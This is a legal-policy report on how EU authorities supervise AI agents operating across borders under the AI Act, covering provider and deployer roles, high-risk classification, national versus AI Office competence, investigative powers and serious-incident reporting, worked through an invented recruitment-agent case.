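# Market surveillance of AI agents that act across national borders

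## What market surveillance is and what AI agents change

Market surveillance means checking products that are already on sale. In the European Union, national authorities check goods such as toys, lifts and radio equipment under the Market Surveillance Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. They can order a company to correct an unsafe product or take it off the market. The EU's AI Act of 2024 extended this method to AI systems, including AI agents, which use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with limited human supervision. A firm can build an agent in one country and run it from a second, and the agent can harm people in several others within minutes.

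A phone charger shows how the method works. An importer brings a new model into the EU through Rotterdam. The manufacturer has tested it against the safety rules and declared that it complies, but no authority has approved it in advance. Months later, inspectors buy a few in a shop, have them tested in a laboratory and learn that the insulation is too thin. The authority can then order the company to correct the problem, stop supplying the charger (a withdrawal) or also take back the ones people have bought (a recall), and it warns its counterparts in other member states. Inspectors can also demand documents, visit business premises unannounced and take samples apart, as *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of how well the AI Act fits agents, explains.

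The AI Act keeps this pattern and adapts it to software. Its definition of a recall includes "disabling the use" of a system, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Authorities can monitor systems remotely and obtain a company's documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. AI systems, too, usually go on sale without prior approval. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most companies assess their own systems, so surveillance authorities may be the first outsiders to examine them.

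### A recruitment agent in seven countries

In an invented case, a Canadian firm sells a recruitment agent that reads CVs, ranks applicants, books interviews and sends the rejection emails itself. The agent runs on a language model from a US laboratory. A Spanish staffing company uses the agent, hosted on servers in Ireland, to fill jobs across Europe. The agent wrongly rejects qualified applicants in Poland and France. It also sends their CVs to a document-reading tool run by a company in Singapore, and their personal data leaks from the tool.

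The Canadian firm is the **provider** of the agent because it developed the system and put it on the EU market under its own name. This would be true wherever the firm was located, and even if it gave the agent away for free. The Spanish company is the **deployer** because it uses the system under its own authority in the course of its business. The US laboratory is also a provider, but of a **general-purpose AI model**, a model that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own systems. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that when an agent is built on another company's model, the law regulates both the agent and the model, and a different company is often responsible for each. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models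 and some of the systems built on them.

"AI agent" has no legal definition. The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the definitions of AI system and general-purpose model are enough to cover agents, though it calls its regulatory thinking on them "only preliminary". The July 2026 amendments did add the words "Agentic AI" to the Act, in a catch-all code that certification bodies use to describe what they are competent to assess.

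Nannini and colleagues give a working description of an agent with five traits. It breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls on outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without asking permission for each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan based on the results. Its use of outside tools most clearly separates it from a language model on its own. When the recruitment agent sends a rejection email, for example, it changes something outside itself, because the applicant loses a chance at a job whether or not anyone at the staffing company has looked at the file.

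### Why many agents are not high-risk

Most of the Act's duties apply only to **high-risk AI systems**. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. A system is also high-risk if its intended use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas such as education, employment and the administration of justice. That list includes CV-sorting software, so the recruitment agent is high-risk. It would still be high-risk if a recruiter approved each rejection, because human involvement does not affect a system's classification under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

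Whether an agent is high-risk under the Act depends on its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Neither autonomy nor a powerful model makes an agent high-risk. Nannini and colleagues sort common agents by the rules they trigger. They class recruitment agents as high-risk, while agents for customer service, coding, marketing and research mostly face transparency duties and whatever other EU laws apply. A bookkeeping agent that pays invoices is outside the high-risk category until someone uses it to judge creditworthiness. The results can look odd, since a coding agent with permission to change a company's live software could plausibly do more damage in an hour than a CV-ranking tool, yet its provider has far fewer duties under the Act.

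The boundary is also hard to find. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an exercise in which experts could not classify nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI. Their own example is an agent that trains employees on the job. Annex III covers vocational training institutions, but it's unclear whether that includes a company's internal training.

Many agents are sold as general assistants. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because those uses would then count as part of its intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote that use.

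If the final guidelines keep that paragraph, many general-purpose agents will be high-risk by default. But the guidelines aren't binding (only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation), and a careful provider can avoid this classification by excluding hiring, credit scoring and the other high-risk uses in everything it publishes. Customers may then use the agent for those things anyway. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, guidance from an industry foundation for agent software, describes how easily this happens. A company takes an agent that summarizes documents, connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose in this way takes on the provider's duties, possibly without noticing.

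### When the rules start to apply

The duties take effect in stages. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were behind schedule. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for most high-risk systems.

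| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, on practices such as harmful manipulation and social scoring |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models; transparency duties for systems that interact with people or generate content |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 |
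| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that the Commission had questioned the model developers OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

If the recruitment agent's wrongful rejections happen in December 2026, the AI Act's requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight will not yet apply because of the postponement. The transparency duties will apply if the agent deals with applicants directly or writes to them, the US laboratory will have its duties as a model provider, and EU data protection law will cover the leak.

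They may not apply in December 2027 either. A high-risk system that is on the market before the new rules start stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The European Parliament and Council explain that a company that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling others of the same type and model. This makes sense for mass-produced machines but is much harder to apply to an agent whose provider rewrites its instructions every week and replaces the underlying model twice a year. Replacing the model looks like a significant change of design and rewording an instruction probably doesn't, but many changes fall between the two. Until there is clearer guidance, providers will first decide which changes are significant, and authorities will have to check those decisions.

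### Where the comparison with goods breaks down

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on three unstated premises: that one can draw a boundary around a system when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the chain has a clear role. They call this approach "artifact-centric" because it attaches duties to a discrete technical object. All three premises hold for a phone charger, as does a fourth, that the product is sold in a place where an inspector can find it.

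A laboratory test of one charger is informative because the others in the batch are the same, but an agent's behavior depends on the tools, permissions and surroundings that its user gives it. Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, which had its Claude model run a small vending business in the company's office. In the first trial the agent lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost. Anthropic tried again with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, and results in the office improved substantially. The same system then ran at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This is an anecdote about two offices and small sums, but an authority that had tested the agent in the first office would have misjudged how it would behave in the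 second.

The law covers products that change after sale through the concept of "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The concept works well enough when a provider releases a new version, but agents can also change gradually as they accumulate memory and adjust to feedback. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If they are right, selling such an agent would be unlawful once the high-risk rules apply. An authority would still have to discover the drift, and the provider would have no record of it.

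Location poses a different problem, because the charger came through a port and sat on a shelf, while the staffing company in Spain only had to open an account with the Canadian firm. The Act applies to providers and deployers outside the EU whenever people use the system's output inside it, so it covers the Canadian firm even if the firm serves its customers from Toronto. But officials from Warsaw have no right to search an office in Canada. Authorities can in some circumstances ask internet intermediaries to restrict access to the interface through which customers reach a system. If that works, it stops every affected user in the country at once, which no charger recall has done.

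An agent also becomes more dangerous when someone gives it a new tool or access to new data, whereas thin insulation is about as dangerous in one kitchen as in the next. If the staffing company connected the Singapore tool six months after it bought the agent, the provider's documents might have been accurate when it wrote them but would now omit the component that leaked. Gardhouse and colleagues see this as a general weakness of the Act, which relies largely on information that companies supply before a system goes on the market.

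With older AI systems, a person usually stood between the output and its effect. A credit-scoring program produces a number, and a loan officer who finds it strange can ignore it. The recruitment agent, however, sends the rejection itself. For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the Act requires a design that lets people understand what the system is doing, override it and stop it safely. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is achievable for many agents. Automatic shutdown only works if someone has foreseen the events that should trigger it, and undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to. An applicant who took a worse job after the rejection, for example, can't be put back where she was. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the provider must design and specify oversight measures, but that the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to put them into practice.

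None of this means that agents escape the AI Act. Gardhouse and colleagues argue only that the Act fits them poorly. One alternative they discuss is to place duties on the developer instead of the product, as recent laws in California and New York do. This avoids the difficulty of classifying each system, but those laws cover only large developers, and a firm like the Canadian one might well be too small. Gardhouse and colleagues would prefer regulators to examine the tools, permissions and interfaces around an agent and to keep monitoring how it behaves in use.

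That is closer to market surveillance than to the paperwork that comes before a sale. The critique is strongest against the idea that a provider can settle an agent's risk class in advance. Checks after sale start from what a product has done, which suits agents better, provided that the authority finds out what happened and can trace it to someone. The recruitment agent shows how quickly tracing can lead to a company that is not on the Act's list of responsible companies. Firms that make tools for agents are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, so their obligations come mostly from their contracts with the companies that use those tools. An authority that begins with the leaked CVs will therefore find that the company in Singapore owes it few if any duties under the AI Act, and will have to work back through Spain and Canada.

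## Which authority is responsible for an agent

Officials who want to trace the leaked CVs through Spain and Canada must first establish that they are responsible for the case. National authorities are responsible for most agents, each within its own territory. Since August 2026, however, the AI Office alone has supervised the providers of some agents, including most agents that the large AI laboratories sell under their own names.

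### National authorities and their territory

*Article 70*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires every member state to designate at least one market surveillance authority. A state with several must choose one as its **single point of contact**. The Commission and the other states' contact points then deal with that authority, according to *Single Point of Contact*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

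Many states have several market surveillance authorities because the Act divides some of the work by sector. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the authority that already checks lifts normally also checks high-risk AI in lifts. Financial supervisors handle high-risk systems that banks and insurers use in direct connection with their financial services. Data protection authorities, or bodies with the same guarantees of independence, supervise high-risk AI used in policing, migration, justice and elections. The Act assigns no sector authority to recruitment, so each state chooses one. An agent's supervisor can therefore change with its task. A bank's agent falls under the authority chosen for recruitment when it ranks job applicants and under the financial supervisor when it scores borrowers.

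The Act has no lead authority for cross-border cases. The Spanish authority can investigate the staffing company because the company has its seat in Spain. The Polish and French authorities can investigate too, because the agent's output affected people on their territory. Ireland, where the servers are, has a weaker claim because the Act's definition of "operators", which Osborne Clarke reproduce, does not include a company that merely hosts software. From December 2027 the Canadian firm will also need an authorised representative in the EU. The representative will give officials a point of contact, but its home state won't have priority over the others.

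Under the AI Act, no authority has to wait for another to act. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a European Parliament research note (Marcelin, 2026), points out that the GDPR, by contrast, requires authorities to cooperate through the one-stop-shop in cross-border cases. Three authorities could therefore ask the Canadian firm for the same documents under the AI Act and reach different conclusions about the same agent, which they would then have to reconcile through the Act's safeguard procedure. They can also propose a joint investigation, coordinated by the AI Office, but only into categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in two or more member states. Article 74 does not oblige anyone to accept the proposal.

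### When the AI Office is competent

Since the July 2026 amendments, the European Commission's *Article 75* has given the AI Office exclusive competence to supervise an AI system in two cases. The first is when the system runs on a general-purpose model and the same provider, or two providers within the same undertaking, developed both. An "undertaking" is EU law's term for a business as an economic unit, so a parent company and its subsidiary usually count as one. The second is when the system is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine, regardless of who developed the model. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

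Four kinds of system stay with national authorities even when one company made both the model and the system:

- systems related to products under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as safety components in the electricity supply
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions provide, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)"
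- systems for the administration of justice

The European Parliament and Council justify these exceptions mainly on the grounds that these sectors already have specialist supervision. The exception for police, border authorities and banks is hard to interpret because Article 74(6) concerns only financial institutions. Lawmakers presumably meant to leave all three groups to national supervisors, but a literal reading would exempt only the banks. The exceptions don't cover systems inside very large platforms and search engines, which stay with the AI Office.

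Employment is not on the list, so if the US laboratory built a recruitment agent on its own model and sold it in Europe, only the AI Office could take enforcement action against the laboratory. The same applies to its coding or research agents, because the rule covers every obligation under the Act, not just those for high-risk systems.

### One agent, two supervisors

The AI Office's competence depends on who provides the agent. It extends to a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. National authorities supervise all other deployers, so the AI Office and a national authority can supervise the same agent at the same time. In the recruitment example, which authorities are responsible depends on who sells the agent and who uses it.

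| Variant | Supervisor of the provider | Supervisor of the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| The Canadian firm sells its agent, built on the US laboratory's model, to the staffing company | National authorities; the AI Office supervises the model | Spanish authority |
| The laboratory sells its own recruitment agent to the staffing company | AI Office | Spanish authority |
| The laboratory buys the Canadian firm, which goes on selling the same agent | AI Office | Spanish authority |
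| The laboratory uses its own agent to hire staff for its Paris office | AI Office | AI Office |
| A very large online platform adds a recruitment agent that runs on another company's model | AI Office | National authorities, for the employers who use it |
| A Spanish bank uses the laboratory's agent to judge borrowers | AI Office | Spanish financial supervisor |
| A Spanish court uses the laboratory's agent to research the law | Data protection authority or an equivalent body | The same body |

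Which authority is responsible for an agent depends on who owns the companies behind it, and very little on how dangerous the agent is. When the laboratory buys the Canadian firm, an authority in Brussels takes over the case, even though the software and its users stay the same.

The responsible authority is unclear in one common situation. Suppose the staffing company subscribes to the laboratory's general assistant and instructs it to rank applicants, although the laboratory has excluded that use. Under Article 25, the staffing company, which is Spanish, then becomes the provider of the high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The laboratory still developed both the model and the assistant, so the Article 75 condition that "the same provider" developed the two can be read either way. National supervision seems the more natural result, since the laboratory never offered a recruitment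 tool. Another paragraph of Article 75 would help in practice, because it requires national authorities to cooperate with the AI Office when they have reason to think that a general-purpose system with at least one possible high-risk use breaks the rules.

Where the AI Office is competent, a national authority that suspects the provider must ask the Office to act. If the Spanish authority thinks the laboratory's own recruitment agent is at fault, it sends a reasoned request through Spain's single point of contact. The request must name the company, describe the facts and the provisions at issue, and explain the grounds for suspicion. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. If it goes ahead, it must tell the contact point about major developments, but Article 75 sets no deadline for finishing the case.

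An agent that ranks 1,000 applicants a day would rank about 120,000 in the four months before the Spanish authority had to receive even a yes or no. During that time, the authority keeps its powers over the staffing company and can act against the company's use of the agent, but it cannot order the laboratory to stop selling the agent to other customers.

Information can also go from the AI Office to a national authority. If the Spanish authority is investigating the Canadian firm's high-risk agent and cannot get the information it needs about the underlying US model, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. Within 30 days, the Office must pass on whatever it considers relevant. This route is probably the more useful of the two for agents from small companies, because a firm that rents a model often knows little about how the laboratory trained or tested it.

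### What investigators can demand

National authorities get most of their powers from Article 14(4) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which lawmakers wrote in 2019 with goods in mind. Article 74 of the AI Act adds access to data sets and source code. The AI Office has all of these powers plus a few of its own under the new Article 75a.

| Power | Legal basis | Does it presuppose premises or a physical product? |
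|---|---|---|
| Demand documents, technical data and access to embedded software | Article 14(4)(a) | No |
| Demand details of the supply chain and of similar models | Article 14(4)(b) | Partly: it also covers quantities on the market |
| Find out who owns a website | Article 14(4)(c) | No |
| Inspect sites unannounced and check products physically | Article 14(4)(d) | Yes, but authorities may do it remotely for AI |
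| Enter business premises, land and vehicles | Article 14(4)(e) | Yes |
| Open an investigation on their own initiative | Article 14(4)(f) | No |
| Order corrections, restrict or withdraw products, impose penalties | Article 14(4)(g) to (i) | No, though withdrawal and recall began as measures for goods |
| Buy samples under a false identity and reverse-engineer them | Article 14(4)(j) | Yes, but authorities may do it remotely for AI |
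| Have online content removed or access to a site restricted, as a last resort against serious risk | Article 14(4)(k) | No |
| Obtain full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data | Article 74(12) | No |
| Obtain source code | Article 74(13) | No |
| Order access to a system and explanations of it | Article 75a(6), AI Office only | No |
| Order a company to retain data and documents | Article 75a(6), AI Office only | No |
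| Seal premises and records during an inspection | Article 75a(4), AI Office only | Yes |

Some powers written for goods adapt well to agents. Just as an official can buy a charger in a shop to test it, an official could open an account as an invented employer, send the recruitment agent a batch of made-up CVs and compare the rankings. The test would cover only the default settings, not the staffing company's own instructions or the document reader from Singapore.

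The power to enter premises is harder to adapt, because even the AI Office's inspectors may enter only premises located in the Union. If a large US laboratory has an office in Dublin or Paris, they can enter that office, although the relevant records may be in California. A small Canadian firm that sells through a website has no premises they can enter.

To get access to source code, an authority must show that it needs the code to assess whether a high-risk system meets the requirements, and that tests and audits using the provider's data and documents have proved insufficient. Even then, the code may explain little of an agent's behavior, because it is mostly the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. Much of the behavior comes from the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and from written instructions, but Article 74(13) mentions only source code.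 This power and the one over data sets also apply only to high-risk systems, so they will be of little use to investigators before December 2027.

The power to order a company to retain data could matter most for agents, because a record of what an agent did may disappear before anyone asks for it. Yet Article 75a gives this power only to the AI Office. Neither Article 14(4) nor Article 74 has an express equivalent, although member states can give their own authorities more powers than EU law requires. A Spanish official who suspects the Canadian firm's agent may therefore have to demand the records at once, before knowing which ones matter, whereas the AI Office could order the laboratory to delete nothing.

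The AI Office can ask a company for information by "simple request" or by formal decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but if it answers, it can be fined for incorrect or misleading information. A formal decision obliges it to answer. If it doesn't, the Office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day of delay.

### Who is there to do the work

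Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of their plans. As of March 2026, the European Commission's list of single points of contact had entries for only eight of the 27 states, according to Marcelin. The Commission marked three of the eight, including Spain's, as awaiting a final national decision. France and Poland, where the rejected applicants live, had no entry. These gaps matter because a national authority has to send its requests to the AI Office through its country's contact point.

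The most recent full count dates from 17 June 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, judged that nine member states had clearly designated the authorities the Act requires, twelve had partly done so and six had not. Austria, for example, had set up an advice desk but had not appointed a market surveillance authority. Some states may have designated their authorities since then, but on 6 August B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that the new rules applied and people in Denmark still had no national body to complain to.

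The law firm CMS gives a very different number, about 2,000 authorities, in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. That total most likely includes the many bodies that already check particular products, whereas the Future of Life Institute asked whether each state had made a clear choice under the AI Act, so the two counts can both be right. This makes it hard for someone with a complaint about an agent to know where to take it, because many authorities might be competent and many countries have not clearly settled which one is.

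Little is known about how many staff national authorities have, and no EU-wide figure appears to be public. Article 70 requires them to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Member states must report on staff and money every two years, beginning in August 2025, but the reports go to the Commission and the European AI Board, where the states are represented.

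The AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). This widely quoted figure gives a sense of scale, but it covers only one unit and doesn't show how many people supervise agents. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources were not keeping up with its tasks. Eight think tanks later asked for 160 staff by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech industry site AI Founders. The article expects enforcement to be selective and driven by complaints until the team grows. The criticism was continuing in October, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

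Lawmakers responded by adding a sentence to the Act that promises the AI Office "adequate resources", subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure, but specifies no amount. The Office can also recover the full cost of its work from a company that does not comply, but it has to pay for the investigation first.

### Brussels or the member states

The strongest practical reason for central supervision is that a laboratory usually sells the same agent everywhere. If a design flaw causes wrongful rejections in Poland, it probably causes them in Portugal too, and one investigation can deal with both. The AI Office already supervises the model, so it can examine the model and the agent together. Otherwise, 27 countries would have to compete for the few specialists who can examine such systems.

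Another concern is uneven enforcement, which researchers cited by Marcelin warn could result from leaving most of the Act to national authorities. A provider could face an active authority in one country and none in another. In *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, Schrepel (2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half apply the AI Act. He thinks the way states enforce the rules is now a bigger challenge to the single market than the rules themselves.

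According to slides on the amendments from the Council of the EU, the Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act, which should make it easier to coordinate cases about large platforms. The final law from the European Parliament and Council limits this advantage, because officials may use information they obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

One argument for national supervision is that national authorities are closer to the people harmed and to the deployer, whose instructions and choice of tools shape what an agent does. A rejected job applicant in Kraków will complain in Polish to a Polish body, and whether the rejection was discriminatory may depend on Polish labor law. The AI Office also depends on national authorities, because it can ask their officials to carry out inspections for it. The Council's slides compare this help to the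 assistance national authorities give the Commission in competition cases. Where national law requires a judge's permission to enter a building, the Office has to apply for that permission.

Article 70 requires national authorities to act independently and impartially. The AI Office is legally part of the Commission, which proposes legislation and negotiates trade agreements with the countries where most of the laboratories are. National authorities may also be under political pressure, but if one hesitates, another can still act, whereas no other authority can enforce the Act against a laboratory if the AI Office hesitates over its agent.

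On balance, the division in Article 75 makes sense for providers. Twenty-seven separate investigations of one laboratory would waste scarce staff, and most national authorities would have little leverage over it. But exclusive competence is useful only if the Office has the capacity to exercise it, and the Office's record is short. The Next Web reported that the Office had trouble getting access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, before its enforcement powers took effect. If the Office often needs the full four months to answer a request, the loss of national powers will seem hard to justify. One remedy would be to let national authorities take temporary measures against a provider while they wait.

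### The draft rules for AI Office proceedings

In outline, the AI Office begins a formal case by opening an investigation, notifying the company and gathering evidence. If it intends to find a breach, it first sends the company its preliminary findings. The company can defend itself or offer commitments, which the Office can make binding in return for closing the case. Otherwise, the Office may find the company non-compliant, order changes and impose a fine. The company can challenge that decision before the EU's Court of Justice.

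The amendments left it to a further regulation to set out how a company gets to see the evidence against it and what restarts the five-year time limit for a fine. The Commission published a draft on 12 October 2026. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), companies would have access to the file only through outside advisers, and any of six investigative steps would restart the five years, up to a maximum of ten. If a breach ended in March 2028, the Office would normally have until March 2033 to impose a fine, but a step taken shortly before that date could extend the deadline to as late as March 2038.

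The debate over the draft is about balancing effective enforcement against the rights of the company. Evidence about an agent will often include other firms' business secrets, such as a customer's records or a competitor's test results. Letting only outside advisers read it protects those firms, but the engineers best able to rebut a technical claim may then never see the evidence for it. Long time limits help a small team with a large caseload, but they leave a company under threat of a fine for years. The team still has to work quickly, because a ten-year limit is of little use if the agent's records are gone after one year.

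Uuk and Andrš's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) broadly supports both the safeguards on access and the time limits. It asks for equal procedural treatment on time limits and stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. This protection matters particularly for agents. The staffing company may hold the best evidence of what went wrong, but if it relies on the laboratory's agent for its daily business, it has good reason not to annoy the laboratory.

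Separate rules for proceedings about models entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the Commission should weigh, for each document, the company's need to see it against the harm that disclosure could do to whoever supplied it. The Commission planned for the draft rules on systems to become law in the last quarter of 2026. Once they do, a laboratory whose own agent causes harm could face separate proceedings about the model and the agent, each with its own rules on access to the file.

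## What must be reported when an agent causes harm

An authority can use its powers only once it knows that something has gone wrong. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and a separate duty, which already applies, covers the most capable general-purpose models. Article 73 formally took effect in August 2026, but on the best reading of the July amendments, it will not require anyone to report an incident involving an agent before December 2027.

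### What counts as a serious incident

A **serious incident** is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the four harms in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) sets out:

- (a) someone's death, or grave damage to their health
- (b) a major breakdown in how critical infrastructure is run, if it can't be undone
- (c) a breach of EU rules that exist to safeguard people's fundamental rights
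- (d) grave damage to property or to the environment

The recruitment agent would most likely fall under (c). The rejections in Poland and France count only if the agent discriminated, for example by marking down women who had taken parental leave, because a mistake alone doesn't infringe anyone's fundamental rights. The leak of CVs could count too, since the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU.

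The word "indirectly" matters when a person approves what an agent proposes. RSM, a consultancy, reads the Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73 as covering output that nudges a person towards a harmful decision. The draft's examples come from medicine, lending and recruitment, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. If recruiters turn down applicants because the agent ranked them last, the Canadian firm can't avoid reporting by arguing that a person made the final decision.

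It is less clear how serious a harm must be before it has to be reported. DLA Piper notes broad industry criticism of vague and undefined terms, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an early academic article, asked how anyone could apply a uniform threshold for seriousness. The draft guidance clarifies some of this. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), whether harm to property is serious depends partly on how significant the property is and whether the damage is permanent, while harm to the environment means irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems.

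Companies still have only the draft guidance. Article 73 required the Commission to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission opened a consultation on its draft in September 2025. It had not published a final version by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and none appears to have come out since.

Near misses are outside the definition. If a recruiter stops the agent just before it sends 500 discriminatory rejections, nobody has to report anything, even though the same fault may be active in other customers' agents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agent security incidents that draws on 23 experts, points out that near misses can be a valuable source of learning. A duty to report all of them would probably overwhelm authorities that are still hiring, but a voluntary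 channel would be a small burden.

### Who reports, where and by when

*Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to report to the market surveillance authorities of the member states where the incident occurred. It isn't obvious where an incident involving an agent occurs. The recruitment agent runs on a server in Ireland, its user is in Spain, and the rejected applicants are in Kraków and Lyon. The most natural reading is that the incident occurred where people were harmed, since the report is meant to help authorities protect people on their territory. The Canadian firm would then report to Poland and France, and a cautious lawyer would advise reporting to Spain as well.

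If the US laboratory sells its own recruitment agent, the reports go to the AI Office instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, added this rule in Article 75(1a). The AI Office must then pass the relevant information to the authority of the state where the provider or its legal representative is located. If the laboratory's representative is in Dublin, the Irish authority will hear about the rejections, but Article 75(1a) does not expressly require the Office to tell the Polish or French authority. For infringements of fundamental rights, the Office must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, though the text doesn't specify which countries' bodies. The AI Office could close this gap by forwarding every report to the states where the victims live.

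The July amendments did not change the deadlines. The second column of the table gives the deadlines in Article 73, and the third gives those for models with systemic risk, as listed in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a survey of AI regulation.

| Type of incident | High-risk system | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
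| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

For high-risk systems, these deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

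Article 3(61) defines a **widespread infringement** as a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms people's collective interests across borders. A breach can qualify if it causes harm in at least two member states other than those where it took place and where the responsible company is based, or if the same operator engages in the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at once. If an agent used in Spain discriminated against applicants in Poland and France, that would probably qualify, so the Canadian firm would have two days to report it instead of fifteen.

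Under Article 73, the deadline runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the staffing company's knowledge counted against the Canadian firm, the firm could miss a two-day deadline before anyone told it what had happened. A more sensible reading is that these words cover deployers who cannot reach the provider and must report in its place. Taylor Wessing also says the deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of a potentially serious incident and sees at least a reasonable likelihood of a causal link.

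After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Keeping an agent unchanged is harder than keeping a physical machine unchanged, because the US laboratory may replace the underlying model without knowing about the incident. The Canadian firm would have to save a copy of its own configuration at once and ask the laboratory to keep the old model available.

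Article 73 gives the authority seven days from receiving the provider's report to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall. The authority must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. But Gardhouse and colleagues found no specific requirement for the provider to report the results of its investigation, so an official who wants to know what caused the discrimination may have to ask.

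### The separate duty for model providers

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable models on the market, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025, sets the deadlines in days. A provider that hasn't signed the Code must still report, but has no fixed number of days in which to do so.

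According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a report under the Code gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and an analysis of the root cause. It also describes the company's response and what the company recommends that the AI Office do. Companies keep the documentation for five years. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025 and, according to act legal, has said that reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing. This could help a company's engineers persuade its lawyers that an early report is safe.

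*Global AI Governance Overview* also says the Code obliges companies that build on a model, and other third parties, to report incidents to the laboratory or the AI Office. But the Code is voluntary, so it can't bind companies that haven't signed it. The US laboratory can give the Canadian firm a reporting channel or require it by contract to report. Otherwise, the laboratory may never learn what its model did inside the recruitment agent.

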